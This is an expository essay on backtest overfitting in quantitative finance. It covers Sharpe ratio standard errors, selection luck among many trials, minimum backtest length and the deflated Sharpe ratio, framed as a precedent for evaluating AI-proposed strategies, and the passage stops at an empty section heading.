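# Backtest overfitting in quantitative finance as a precedent for judging new strategies on historical data

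## Backtests and what they are meant to show

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. Investors run backtests because testing a new strategy by trading it for some years is slow and can be expensive. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes how investors usually study the backtest statistics and then allocate capital to the best performer. This can lead to backtest overfitting, which means choosing a strategy because it fits features of the past data that do not recur.

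The same problem arises outside finance. People who propose a new way to dose a drug or run a power grid often have only logged data to support it, meaning records of past conditions, decisions and outcomes from before the new strategy existed. Advanced AI systems may propose many such strategies, and people will have to decide which to trust. Investors have made similar decisions for decades and have been able to see from later prices how their choices turned out.

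### From logged prices to a record of returns

Bailey and colleagues use the example of a popular rule called crossing moving averages. Every day a trader computes the average price of a stock over the last m days and over the last n days, with m smaller than n. She owns the stock whenever the short average is above the long one and holds cash otherwise. She hopes that a price that has been rising lately will keep rising for a while.

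Suppose m is 2, n is 4, and the log has closing prices of 100, 102, 101, 105, 107 and 104 on six successive days. At the close of day 4 the short average is 103 and the long average 102, so the trader buys at 105. On day 5 the price goes to 107, a gain of 1.90%. The averages are now 106 and 103.75, so she keeps the stock, and on day 6 she loses 2.80%. If buying cost her 0.18% of the sum traded, her record for the two days is +1.72% and −2.80%. In general, write $P_t$ for the closing price on day t, $h_t$ for the holding she chooses at that close (1 for stock, 0 for cash) and c for the cost rate. Leaving out interest on cash, her return on day t is

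$$r_t = h_{t-1}\left(\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}} - 1\right) - c\,|h_{t-1} - h_{t-2}|.$$

A computer can repeat this over decades of prices in a moment, and the resulting series of returns is the backtest.

Nobody knows beforehand that 2 and 4 are good choices, so a researcher working in January 2025 might try short windows of 5, 10, 20 and 50 days against long windows of 100, 150 and 200 days, on prices from 2010 to 2019, and keep the best pair. Each of the twelve pairs is a trial, meaning one strategy or setting that someone evaluates on the data, whether or not she reports it. Her results for 2010–2019 are in-sample, because she used those years to choose the rule. If she kept 2020–2024 out of design and selection, the chosen rule's result on those years is held-out. Its later results are live, because those prices did not exist when she fixed the rule.

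A live record need not involve real money. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. The account mentions no money invested in the strategy, and the test didn't need any to show whether the rule could predict anything.

Held-out data are weaker evidence than live data. The textbook section *The Dangers of Backtesting* gives the main reason, which is that a researcher who sees a poor held-out result naturally adjusts the rule and tries again, and after a few rounds the held-out years have become part of the data she used to design it. Even a researcher who tests a rule only once has lived through the held-out period. Anyone choosing a rule in 2025 knows that shares crashed in early 2020 and then recovered, and it is hard to ignore that when designing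 the rule.

### How long it takes to measure a Sharpe ratio

To compare strategies, investors usually boil the series of returns down to one number, the Sharpe ratio: the mean return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The annual version is

$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of excess returns per period and q is the number of periods in a year. A strategy with a mean monthly excess return of 0.5% and a monthly standard deviation of 2.9% has a monthly ratio of about 0.17 and an annual one of about 0.6. The square root comes in because, over q independent periods, the mean grows q-fold and the standard deviation only √q-fold. Where returns in successive months are correlated the conversion is wrong, and Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, warned against applying √12 to monthly figures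 as a matter of routine.

The number that comes out is an estimate. Lo also derived its sampling distribution, and for independent, normally distributed returns the standard error over y years is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + SR^2/(2q)}{y}}.$$

When the true ratio is near zero, the standard error is 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. This formula also works for a true ratio of 0.6 with monthly data, because the correction is below 1%. Five years of data give a standard error of about 0.45, which is large given that 0.6 is a respectable ratio.

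The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, here about SR × √y, and researchers conventionally want it to reach 2 before they rule out luck. Setting SR × √y equal to 2 gives y = (2/SR)², so a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs 4 years of data, 0.6 needs about 11, and 0.3 needs about 44. But an estimate lands above the truth about as often as below it, so after 11 years a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 has only an even chance of showing a t-statistic of 2. It needs roughly 22 years for a four-in-five chance. This chance is the power of the test, and López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, count neglecting it among five common errors in reading Sharpe ratios.

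The US stock market provides a check on the arithmetic. Pav (2022), in *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio*, used about 94 years of monthly returns, starting in 1927, to compute an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.61, with a standard error of 0.10 and a t-statistic of 6.0. His definition does not subtract the risk-free rate, which makes the ratio higher but hardly affects the standard error. For the ten years 2011–2020, his 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 1.64, so a decade of data was too little to distinguish a decent ratio from an exceptional one.

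Sampling returns more often does not reduce the standard error, which depends on the number of years, y. Pav's switch from monthly to daily returns multiplied the number of observations about twentyfold, but the standard error stayed at 0.10. Real returns also depart from the simple formula, 1/√y, because calm and turbulent days come in runs. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) work out the standard error for that case in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, but 1/√y is good enough for the orders of magnitude here.

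This applies to a single strategy that a researcher chose before the backtest. If she instead ran many trials and picked the best strategy, a t-statistic of 2 is much weaker evidence that it works.

### Why trading is an informative case

Most logs of past decisions show only what followed the choice that was made. If a doctor gave a patient drug A, the hospital's records don't show what drug B would have done. Market data mostly avoid this problem. A trader who buys a hundred shares of a large company hardly moves the price, so it would have been nearly the same had she bought nothing or sold. Anyone can therefore use past prices to compute the return of a strategy that nobody ran, then check the strategy against new prices, which arrive whether or not anyone trades on it.

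A backtest depends on three assumptions. The first is that the simulated orders would have had no market impact, meaning they would not have changed the recorded prices. This is reasonable for an order of a hundred shares but false for a fund that wants a tenth of a day's trading volume, so a backtest that is right for a small account can be wrong for a billion-dollar one. The second is that the researcher knows what trading would have cost, including commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices. The third is that the timestamps are correct, so that each simulated decision uses only the information a trader had at that moment.

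Even with all three in place, there is only one history to test on. *The Dangers of Backtesting* therefore argues that a backtest is not an experiment, because it cannot be repeated under controlled conditions as a physics experiment can, and that its proper use is to discard bad strategies. That advice seems right, though it will sometimes lead to discarding a good strategy. Over five years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 will show a negative one about 9% of the time. In practice, investors mostly want a backtest as a forecast. Bailey and colleagues accordingly call a backtest realistic when its in-sample performance is consistent with its performance on data outside the design sample.

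### Four reasons why later results fall short

A strategy's later results often don't match its backtest. The gap can come from luck in selecting the strategy, changes in market conditions, look-ahead bias, and costs and execution that the simulation left out. These causes require different remedies and show up in different data.

Selection luck is the part of the winner's score that comes from having been picked as the best of many noisy scores. The researcher with her twelve pairs of windows will see twelve different Sharpe ratios even if all the pairs are equally good, and some of the top one's lead will come from chance. That part disappears when she evaluates the winner on held-out or live data. The resulting drop does not make the strategy worthless. Bailey and colleagues suspect that backtested strategies that clearly beat the market typically combine a valid insight with some overfitting.

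When market conditions change, by contrast, the backtest was right about the past, but past results no longer indicate how the strategy will perform. The causes that Bailey and colleagues list include structural breaks, the bursting of bubbles and overcrowded investment opportunities. A strategy's own success can cause crowding, where many investors hold the same positions. Other investors find the strategy, their buying removes the profit, and when some of them have to sell, all of them lose money together.

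When a strategy does worse than its backtest, it can be hard to tell whether the backtest was lucky or the world has changed, and the manager has an incentive to blame the world. Bailey and colleagues reject that excuse for rules that trade on seasonal patterns. They argue that such rules will disappoint because the effect "was never there", not because traders discovered it and traded it away. One way to separate the two explanations is to look at where performance drops. If the strategy was chosen by luck, performance drops outside the data used to choose it, even when the held-out data are older. A change in the world instead causes a drop at some calendar date, so the older data should still look fine.

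Look-ahead bias is the use in a backtest of information that was not available at the simulated date. In the six-day example, a careless program might count the stock as held on day 4, the day whose closing price triggered the purchase. That adds a 3.96% gain that no trader could have earned. Because short averages tend to cross above long ones just after a rise, the error repeatedly inflates the rule's returns. Even buying at the day-4 close is doubtful, because the trader needs that price to compute the signal, so a cautious researcher delays the trade. Other leaks are harder to spot, such as when a language model has learned about the test period from its training data. Holding data out does not prevent look-ahead bias, because the same leak can affect both samples, but a live record does, whether or not real money is traded.

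Only trading with real money shows a strategy's full costs, because a live record on paper can contain the same optimistic assumptions about costs and execution as the backtest. Suppose the earlier strategy, with a mean excess return of 6% a year before costs and a standard deviation of 10%, goes fully into the stock and fully out again six times a year, and each of the twelve trades costs 0.18%. Costs then reduce the return by about 2.2 percentage points a year, the Sharpe ratio falls from 0.6 to about 0.38, and the time needed to reach a t-statistic of 2 rises from 11 years to about 27.

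Part of the execution problem comes from the simulation software. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) ran 15 strategies through five backtest engines, the programs that turn a strategy and a price log into a record of returns. One engine was their own and four were open-source libraries. On each trading date, an engine values the portfolio, calculates how far each holding is from its target, deducts costs in proportion to the amount traded, and resets the holdings. The study used daily prices from 2020 to 2024 for 180 S&P 500 stocks, divided into 30 groups of six.

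With costs set to zero, all five engines gave identical results. With costs of 0.18% per trade, any two engines' results differed by at most 0.28% of total return for a strategy that is similar to the crossing rule and holds each stock while its price is above its 200-day average. Much of this difference arose because some engines recorded the starting value before the first purchase and others after it. The largest gap, 3.71% of total return, came from a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month at doubled costs. Yin and colleagues convert that gap into $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio, but it built up over five years, so the yearly figure is at most about a fifth of that. The choice of engine never changed the sign of the Sharpe ratio. For the strategy that came closest to a change of sign, the engines' ratios were within 0.01 of each other, while the standard error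 from having only five years of data is about 0.45.

So the software looks like a minor worry next to sampling noise, provided it works, but the libraries agreed closely only after a good deal of repair. Backtrader, one of the four, divides the commission rate by 100 by default, so someone who types in 0.18% pays almost nothing in the simulation, yet its output looked plausible. NautilusTrader, which the team had to exclude, stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without an error message. A user who runs only one engine would not have caught either fault.

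All 180 stocks have complete prices to the end of 2024, so the sample excludes every firm that failed or sold itself along the way. Nobody could have picked that sample in January 2020. Yin and colleagues say that the complete prices remove survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from studying only the firms that lasted, but requiring them is closer to introducing it. This hardly matters for comparing engines, because every engine received the same prices, but it would be look-ahead bias in a test of whether any of the 15 strategies makes money. The study also models trading costs only as proportional to trade size, without market impact, so the engines' agreement is not evidence of what a large fund would pay.

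## How searching many strategies produces good backtests by chance

Suppose a researcher backtests ten strategies on one year of prices and none of them has any edge, so every true Sharpe ratio is zero. With so little data, the standard error is about 1, so her ten estimates will scatter widely around zero. If she reports only the best, its Sharpe ratio will average 1.57, which most investors would be happy with. This calculation is the core of Bailey and colleagues' 2014 argument, and it requires only a formula for the largest of N random draws.

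### The best of N worthless strategies

Among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one on average exceeds α = Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N], where Z⁻¹[p] is the value that a single draw stays below with probability p. For ten draws, α is 1.28. This is a rough estimate of the largest draw, whose average is higher because it sometimes lands far above α.

The size of the correction depends on how fast the tail thins out. Let β be the extra distance above α at which the average number of draws still higher has fallen from 1 to 1/e, so that α + β = Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)]. If the tail keeps thinning at that rate, the average number of draws above α + xβ is e⁻ˣ, and for large N the chance that there are none is exp(−e⁻ˣ). This is the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, γ ≈ 0.577. The expected maximum is therefore

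$$E[\max_N] \approx \alpha + \gamma\beta.$$

For ten draws the formula gives 1.57 and the exact answer is 1.54, so it works well even for small N.

A cruder formula shows how the maximum grows. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest draw is at most the sum of the same quantity over all N draws, and that sum averages N exp(t²/2). The expected maximum is therefore at most (ln N)/t + t/2. Setting t to √(2 ln N) makes this as small as possible and gives

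$$E[\max_N] \le \sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

For ten draws the bound is a loose 2.15, but it holds even when the draws are correlated.

Over y years the scores scatter less, and the expected best of N worthless strategies is the formula's value divided by √y.

| Independent trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | Expected best, 5 years | Years that bring the expected best down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
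| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

The expected best Sharpe ratio rises fastest over the first few trials. It already reaches 1.57 after ten trials on a year of data, while going from a thousand trials to a million raises it by only about half.

When a researcher tests 45 worthless strategies on five years of data, the highest Sharpe ratio averages 1. The chance that it reaches 1 is only about 44%, because a few very high maxima pull up the average. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 235 independent trials. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that a researcher who tries more than 45 strategies on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to produce a worthless one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.

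Still, a researcher can easily run 235 trials without noticing. A rule with eight on/off settings has 256 versions, and a computer can test them all in moments. An investor who sees only the winner can't tell how many versions were tested. Bailey and colleagues compare this to an old fraud, in which a manager sends a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half of them that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month he repeats this with only the people who got the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts and may give him their savings. Investors who aren't told about a researcher's failed trials are in the same position as those ten people, though the researcher may be honest.

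### The minimum backtest length

Turning the formula around gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the best of N worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of S:

$$\text{MinBTL} \approx \left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{S}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{S^2}.$$

The last column of the table gives these years for S = 1. With only two years of data, seven trials are enough to bring the expected best to about 1.

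Bailey and colleagues call this length necessary but not sufficient. On a shorter backtest, the best of N worthless strategies would on average beat S, so a score of S is no reason to believe in the winner. A longer backtest does not rule out luck, because the formula limits only the average best score. With 45 trials on six years of data, a year more than the minimum, there is still a 28% chance that at least one worthless strategy scores at least 1. The formula also accounts only for luck from selection, so a backtest of any length can still suffer from look-ahead bias or understated costs. N has to include every trial, even those the researcher abandoned after a quick look.

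### A profitable rule from random prices

To show how this looks in practice, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, from a random walk, in which past prices carry no information about future ones. They then searched for the best monthly trading rule, of the kind that seasonal traders use. Each rule had an entry day (22 options), a holding period (20), a stop-loss level at which the trader gives up on that month's position (10), and a choice between betting on a rise and betting on a fall. That makes 8,800 combinations. (They list eleven stop-loss levels, which would make 9,680, but the difference hardly matters.)

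The best rule was to buy on the 11th business day of the month and hold for four days. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero was less than 1%, according to a test designed for a single strategy. Someone who found this rule in real prices could easily think of a reason for it, such as the dates when people are paid.

That was a single simulated series. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) repeated a similar search 400 times and tested each winning strategy on a second random series. The Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 in-sample and on zero in the second series. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) reports that forecasting equations are even easier to overfit than seasonal rules. Its program tries to predict a random series from sums, powers and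 products of the series' own past values, and it tends to find higher Sharpe ratios than the search over seasonal rules does.

### What a held-out set protects against

One remedy is to test the winning strategy on held-out data. If the researcher looks at that data only once, the number of in-sample trials doesn't matter, although Bailey and colleagues reject the method for ignoring it. Biau (2026) explains in *The Random Analyst* that the chance fluctuations in a fresh sample had no influence on which strategy won, so they are as likely to hurt the winner as to help it. The held-out score is therefore a fair but noisy estimate.

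Held-out data protects less each time the researcher tests another rule on it. Suppose the researcher who held out 2020–2024 accepts any rule with a Sharpe ratio above 0.5 on those years, and all her rules are worthless. With a standard error of 0.45, each rule has a 13% chance of passing. If she tries a new rule on the same five years after every failure, she has an even chance of a pass within five attempts. The held-out score she reports is then the best of several, so the expected-maximum formula applies to it, with N equal to the number of rules she has tested on those years. After ten worthless rules, the best held-out Sharpe ratio averages 0.70.

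Repeating the whole search on new data can reproduce a false result, so it is no substitute for retesting the same strategy. In one of Biau's examples, a researcher picks the best of 2,981 candidates, each with a true value of zero and an estimate whose standard error is 0.1. The highest estimate averages 0.35, with a standard deviation of only 0.033 across repetitions of the search. Two teams searching separate data would therefore report almost the same figure and might take the agreement as confirmation, even though the true value is zero and they would almost certainly have picked different candidates.

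### When the winner goes on to lose money

If past luck doesn't affect later returns, the best performer among worthless strategies should earn nothing on average afterwards. Bailey and colleagues checked this by simulating random walks and choosing the one with the best first half. Its Sharpe ratio was typically between 1.2 and 2.6 in the first half and between −1.5 and 1.5 in the second, centred on zero. With trading costs, the average second-half result would be a small loss.

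They also argue that the winner can lose money on later data, even before costs, through what they call compensation effects. In one simulation, they shifted every path so that all had the same mean return over the whole period. If that mean is zero and the two halves are equally long, a path that gained 5% in the first half must lose 5% in the second, so the strategy with the best in-sample score has the worst score afterwards. Their proof assumes that all strategies have the same volatility in both halves, though they say a longer proof could drop this assumption. Strategies in a real market need not all end up with the same mean return, which is a larger problem for the argument.

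Their more realistic version concerns a strategy's cumulative profit $m_t$, which follows

$$m_t = (1-\varphi)\mu + \varphi\, m_{t-1} + \sigma\varepsilon_t,$$

where φ lies between 0 and 1 and the ε's are independent normal shocks. The equation pulls cumulative profit back towards the level μ. With φ = 0.995, half of any gap closes in about 138 observations. The strategy that looks best at the end of the backtest is likely to be one whose profit is far above μ, so it should give some of that profit back. The proof again assumes equal volatilities, and it also needs the same process for every candidate. Its conclusion holds on average, not in every case.

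The most important assumption is that total profit returns to a fixed level, so no candidate makes money in the long run. Bailey and colleagues defend it by saying that serial correlation is common in hedge fund performance. But serial correlation can also help the winner, which should keep its lead for a while if good months tend to follow good months. Losses after selection are plausible in particular cases, such as a strategy that made its money in a bubble, but they are not a general consequence of overfitting. In their abstract, Bailey and colleagues claim negative returns only "under memory effects". Elsewhere they write that, without controls for overfitting, good backtest performance "is an indicator of negative future results", which is a broader claim than they prove.

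### When some of the strategies do work

The calculation so far assumes that every candidate strategy is worthless. A fund manager could fairly object that her strategies come from economic reasoning and that some have a real edge. The calculation then has to allow for differences in true quality as well as luck.

Suppose a researcher backtests 100 strategies on five years of data, and their true Sharpe ratios are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The true ratios have a variance of 0.09 and the estimation error has a variance of 1/5 = 0.20, so the backtested Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.29 and a standard deviation of about 0.54. The best of the 100 should be about 2.53 standard deviations above the mean, a backtested Sharpe ratio of about 1.36.

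Only 0.09/0.29 of the variance in the scores, or 31%, comes from true differences. Among strategies with any given score, the true Sharpe ratio averages 31% of that score, which is 0.42 for the winner. The other 0.94 of the winner's score is selection luck, so the score overstates the expected true ratio by a factor of about three. The winner is still the best choice, because shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. A strategy picked at random would have an expected Sharpe ratio of zero, and the chance that the winner's true ratio is negative is only about 5%.

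This error can turn a good strategy into a losing investment. Under the Kelly rule, which sizes bets to maximise long-run growth, the right bet for a given volatility is proportional to the Sharpe ratio, and anyone who bets more than twice the right amount loses money in the long run. A Kelly investor who believed the Sharpe ratio of 1.36 would bet about three times the right amount. Bailey and colleagues warn more generally that overfitted scores lead to too much leverage.

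More data makes the winner's score more accurate and the winner better on average. With 20 years of data instead of five, the winner's expected score falls to 0.95 and its expected true value rises to 0.61. Searching more widely also helps, provided the extra candidates are as good as the earlier ones. With 1,000 strategies on five years of data, the winner's expected true value is 0.54 instead of 0.42, although its expected score rises to 1.75. Inflated scores are therefore not in themselves a reason to test fewer ideas.

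In practice the researcher doesn't know that the true spread is 0.3, but she can estimate it by subtracting the error variance from the variance of her scores. The James–Stein estimator does roughly this and then shrinks the winner's score towards the average of all the scores. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, tested it on simulated returns and found almost no bias when the true Sharpe ratios were normally distributed. In that case, subtracting the expected maximum for worthless strategies overcorrected. In the example, it would leave 1.36 − 1.13 = 0.23, about half the true value.

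Shrinkage is less accurate with other distributions. If true ratios take only two values, far apart, the James–Stein estimate is somewhat too high. If one strategy is far better than 99 bad ones, its raw score is nearly right, because luck contributed little to its win. The raw score is least useful for comparing the winners of different searches, where one researcher may have tried ten ideas and another two thousand. Across 60,000 simulations that varied the number of strategies, the length of the data and the spread of true ratios, Pav found that the winner's true Sharpe ratio had a rank correlation of 0.21 with its raw score and 0.76 with its James–Stein estimate.

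### Correlated trials

The calculations so far assume that the trials' errors are independent, but variants of a single rule usually make money on the same days. Suppose every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a part shared by all the strategies and a part specific to that strategy. The specific part has a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error. The shared part changes all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which strategy scores highest. Selection luck comes only from the specific parts, so the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

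If the twelve pairs of moving-average windows were all worthless, their expected best score on ten years of prices would be 0.53 if they were independent, but only 0.24 with a correlation of 0.8. In the seasonal demonstration, 8,800 independent trials would have an expected best score of about 1.92. The actual best was 1.27, about what 100 independent trials would give, though a single simulated series gives only a rough indication of the size of the effect. Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the number of independent trials, for example with principal component analysis. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes a similar adjustment for the deflated Sharpe ratio, a test that compares a strategy's score with the expected maximum.

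Correlated errors also make it easier to pick a good strategy. In the example of 100 strategies with some real edge, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors lowers the winner's expected score from 1.36 to 1.10 and raises its expected true value from 0.42 to 0.52. As the correlation approaches 1, selection luck disappears, and Pav found that corrections that ignore the correlation then shrink the score far too much. But the shared part of the error remains. If all 100 strategies buy stocks that have been rising, and the five years happened to suit such strategies, every score is too high, and comparing the candidates won't reveal it.

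The expected-maximum formula also depends on the errors being normally distributed. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives an upper limit that holds for any distribution, as long as no two errors are negatively correlated. For 100 candidates with equal standard errors, that limit is 9.9 standard errors, compared with an expected maximum of 2.5 when the errors are independent and normal. Sharpe ratios computed over several years are usually close enough to normal that the true figure is nearer 2.5, but a strategy with rare, very large gains could be an exception.

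Using the results of earlier trials to design later ones creates a further problem. Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent, worthless trading signals on five years of data, reverses the ones that lost money, and backtests all 100 together in equal amounts on the same data. After the reversals, the signals have an average Sharpe ratio of about 0.36. Because their errors are independent, combining them multiplies this by ten, to about 3.6 before costs. She has run only 101 backtests, for which the formula predicts a best Sharpe ratio of 1.13. The formula fails here because she used the results to build the final strategy, in effect choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting the signs.

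*In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) reports that strategies combining several signals in a fitted model keep a smaller share of their in-sample Sharpe ratio on other data as the number of signals rises. They keep a larger share when the backtest is longer or the true Sharpe ratio is higher.

This matters for automated searches, which usually build on their earlier results. In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite a Bitcoin trading strategy hundreds of times, each time starting from earlier versions. They argue that √(2 ln N) is a conservative ceiling on the gain from luck because the trials depend on one another. That would be true of a fixed list of similar strategies, but a search that uses its earlier scores to choose new trials can exceed the ceiling, as the 100 signals do. This problem does not affect their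 main argument, which is that the gains also appeared on held-out data not used in the selection.

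## The deflated Sharpe ratio

A researcher shows an investor a backtest of 1,250 trading days, about five years, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5. She tells him it was the best of 100 trials. He can use the expected-maximum formula to calculate the average Sharpe ratio of the best of 100 worthless strategies, but he also needs to know how far above that average a result must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposed a single number for this purpose, the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), which lies between 0 and 1. This strategy has a DSR of 0.90, below the usual pass mark of 0.95.

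### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

The DSR builds on an earlier measure, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR), from Bailey and López de Prado's *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*. The PSR is the confidence that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds some benchmark SR*, given one record of returns:

$$PSR(SR^*) = Z\left[\frac{\widehat{SR} - SR^*}{s}\right], \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(1 + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}\,\widehat{SR}^2 - \gamma_3\,\widehat{SR}\right).$$

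Here $\widehat{SR}$ is the estimated Sharpe ratio per observation, T is the number of returns, γ₃ is their skewness (how lopsided they are) and γ₄ is their kurtosis (how fat the tails are). Z[x] is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. The standard error of the estimate is s, so the fraction is the distance between the estimate and the benchmark in standard errors. Normal returns have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, so for them the expression in round brackets becomes 1 + SR²/2, as in Lo's formula.

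Suppose the researcher's daily returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the lowest kurtosis possible with that skewness. Only a distribution with two possible outcomes has this minimum, so the strategy gains about 0.46 standard deviations on 11 days out of 12 and loses about 3.1 on the other. Its Sharpe ratio is harder to estimate than that of a strategy with normal returns. A sample that contains too few of the big losses has a mean that is too high and a volatility that is too low, and both errors raise the ratio.

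With 250 trading days a year, an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 is a daily ratio of 0.158. The expression in parentheses is 1 + 0.056 + 0.474, or about 1.53, which makes the standard error about 23% larger than for normal returns. The estimate is still 4.5 standard errors above zero, so the PSR against a benchmark of zero is above 0.9999.

The shape of the returns matters more in short monthly records. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives the example of a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years. Its PSR against zero would be 0.982 if its returns were normal, but it is 0.913 with their skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2. But the correction uses the sample's skewness, so it can't allow for a crash that hasn't happened yet, and a fund that sells crash insurance through five calm years will still look safe.

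### The luck threshold

A PSR against zero treats the strategy as the only one the researcher tried. The DSR replaces the benchmark of zero with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless trials would reach on average:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\; E[\max_N].$$

V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios and N is the number of independent trials. As before, $E[\max_N]$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, and √V converts it into a Sharpe ratio. The DSR is the PSR evaluated at this threshold:

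$$DSR = PSR(SR_0) = Z\left[\frac{\widehat{SR} - \sqrt{V}\; E[\max_N]}{s}\right].$$

If the annual Sharpe ratios of the 100 trials have a variance of 1/2, the daily variance is 1/500 and √V is 0.0447. The expected maximum of 100 trials is 2.53 standard deviations, so SR₀ is 0.113 a day, or 1.79 a year. The strategy's daily Sharpe ratio of 0.158 exceeds this threshold by 0.045, or 1.28 standard errors, so its deflated Sharpe ratio is Z[1.28], or 0.90. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) computes the same example in code with 252 trading days a year and gets 0.8997.

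The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of trials, with V fixed at 1/2.

| Independent trials | Threshold (annual) | DSR, skewness −3 and kurtosis 10 | DSR, normal returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 46 | 1.59 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The strategy passes if the researcher ran at most 46 trials. If its returns had been normally distributed, the limit would have been 88. In this example, the number of trials matters much more than the shape of the return distribution.

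The approximation for the expected maximum fails for a single trial because it contains Z⁻¹[0], which is minus infinity. But the expected value of one draw is its mean, which is zero for a worthless strategy, so the threshold is zero and there is no correction for selection. A researcher can claim a single trial only if she fixed the strategy before she saw how it performed on the data.

Bailey and López de Prado also solve the PSR formula for T, which gives the minimum track record length. At the same Sharpe ratio, the researcher would need 167 days to reach a PSR of 0.95 against a threshold of zero, but about 2,050 days, more than eight years, against a threshold of 0.113.

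### Counting the trials

The investor can compute the skewness and kurtosis from the returns he sees, but he has to take the researcher's word for N and V. If she reports only the ten best of her 100 trials, both inputs fall. The annual threshold drops from 1.79 to about 0.46, and the DSR rises from 0.90 to above 0.999. The ten reported trials have an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.2, which is a warning sign because worthless strategies should average zero.

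Even an honest researcher may not know how many trials lie behind her result. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) points out that it is hard to say which looks at the data count as tests. She may have borrowed her idea from a colleague who had already tried twenty others on the same prices. Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, argue that when nobody knows the number of trials, no Sharpe ratio is high enough to rule out a fluke. They add that most academic journals don't require authors to report that number.

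Software can count the trials in an automated search. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), AI agents have to submit every strategy they compose to one evaluation program, which records it. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could trade profitably on company news, and logged every variant in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions. With 545 trials and 139 days of returns, the threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of the pre-registered strategies passed. Such a ledger still omits whatever the researchers tried before they started it.

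The researcher also has to reduce correlated trials to an effective number of independent ones. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) says independence is hard to determine and points to a clustering algorithm as a remedy. In the procedure described in the encyclopedia article *Deflated Sharpe ratio*, the researcher computes the correlations between the trials' returns, groups trials that move together, and combines each group into one portfolio, giving less weight to the more volatile strategies. The number of groups becomes N, and the variance of the groups' Sharpe ratios becomes V.

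*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) used this method to reduce 2,304 trials to nine groups. The chosen strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 over 179 months, against a threshold of 0.11, and its DSR was 0.40. Counting all 2,304 trials as independent, with the same V, would have lowered the DSR to about 0.02. The choice between nine and 2,304 hardly matters here, because the strategy's PSR against zero is only about 0.89, even assuming normal returns.

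N and V have to come from the same list of trials. If every pair of trials has correlation ρ, that correlation already shrinks the variance of the raw Sharpe ratios by a factor of 1 − ρ, so a researcher who keeps that variance and also cuts N corrects for correlation twice. But if she uses the raw list for both, she can lower the threshold by running more trials. If she adds 900 near-copies of a strategy with an average score, V falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, the annual threshold falls from 1.79 to 0.73, and the DSR rises above 0.999. Clustering prevents this because the copies form a single group. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* instead estimates the effective number of trials from the parameter settings, not the returns, so it may count two settings separately even if they lead to the same trades.

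### A search with every trial disclosed

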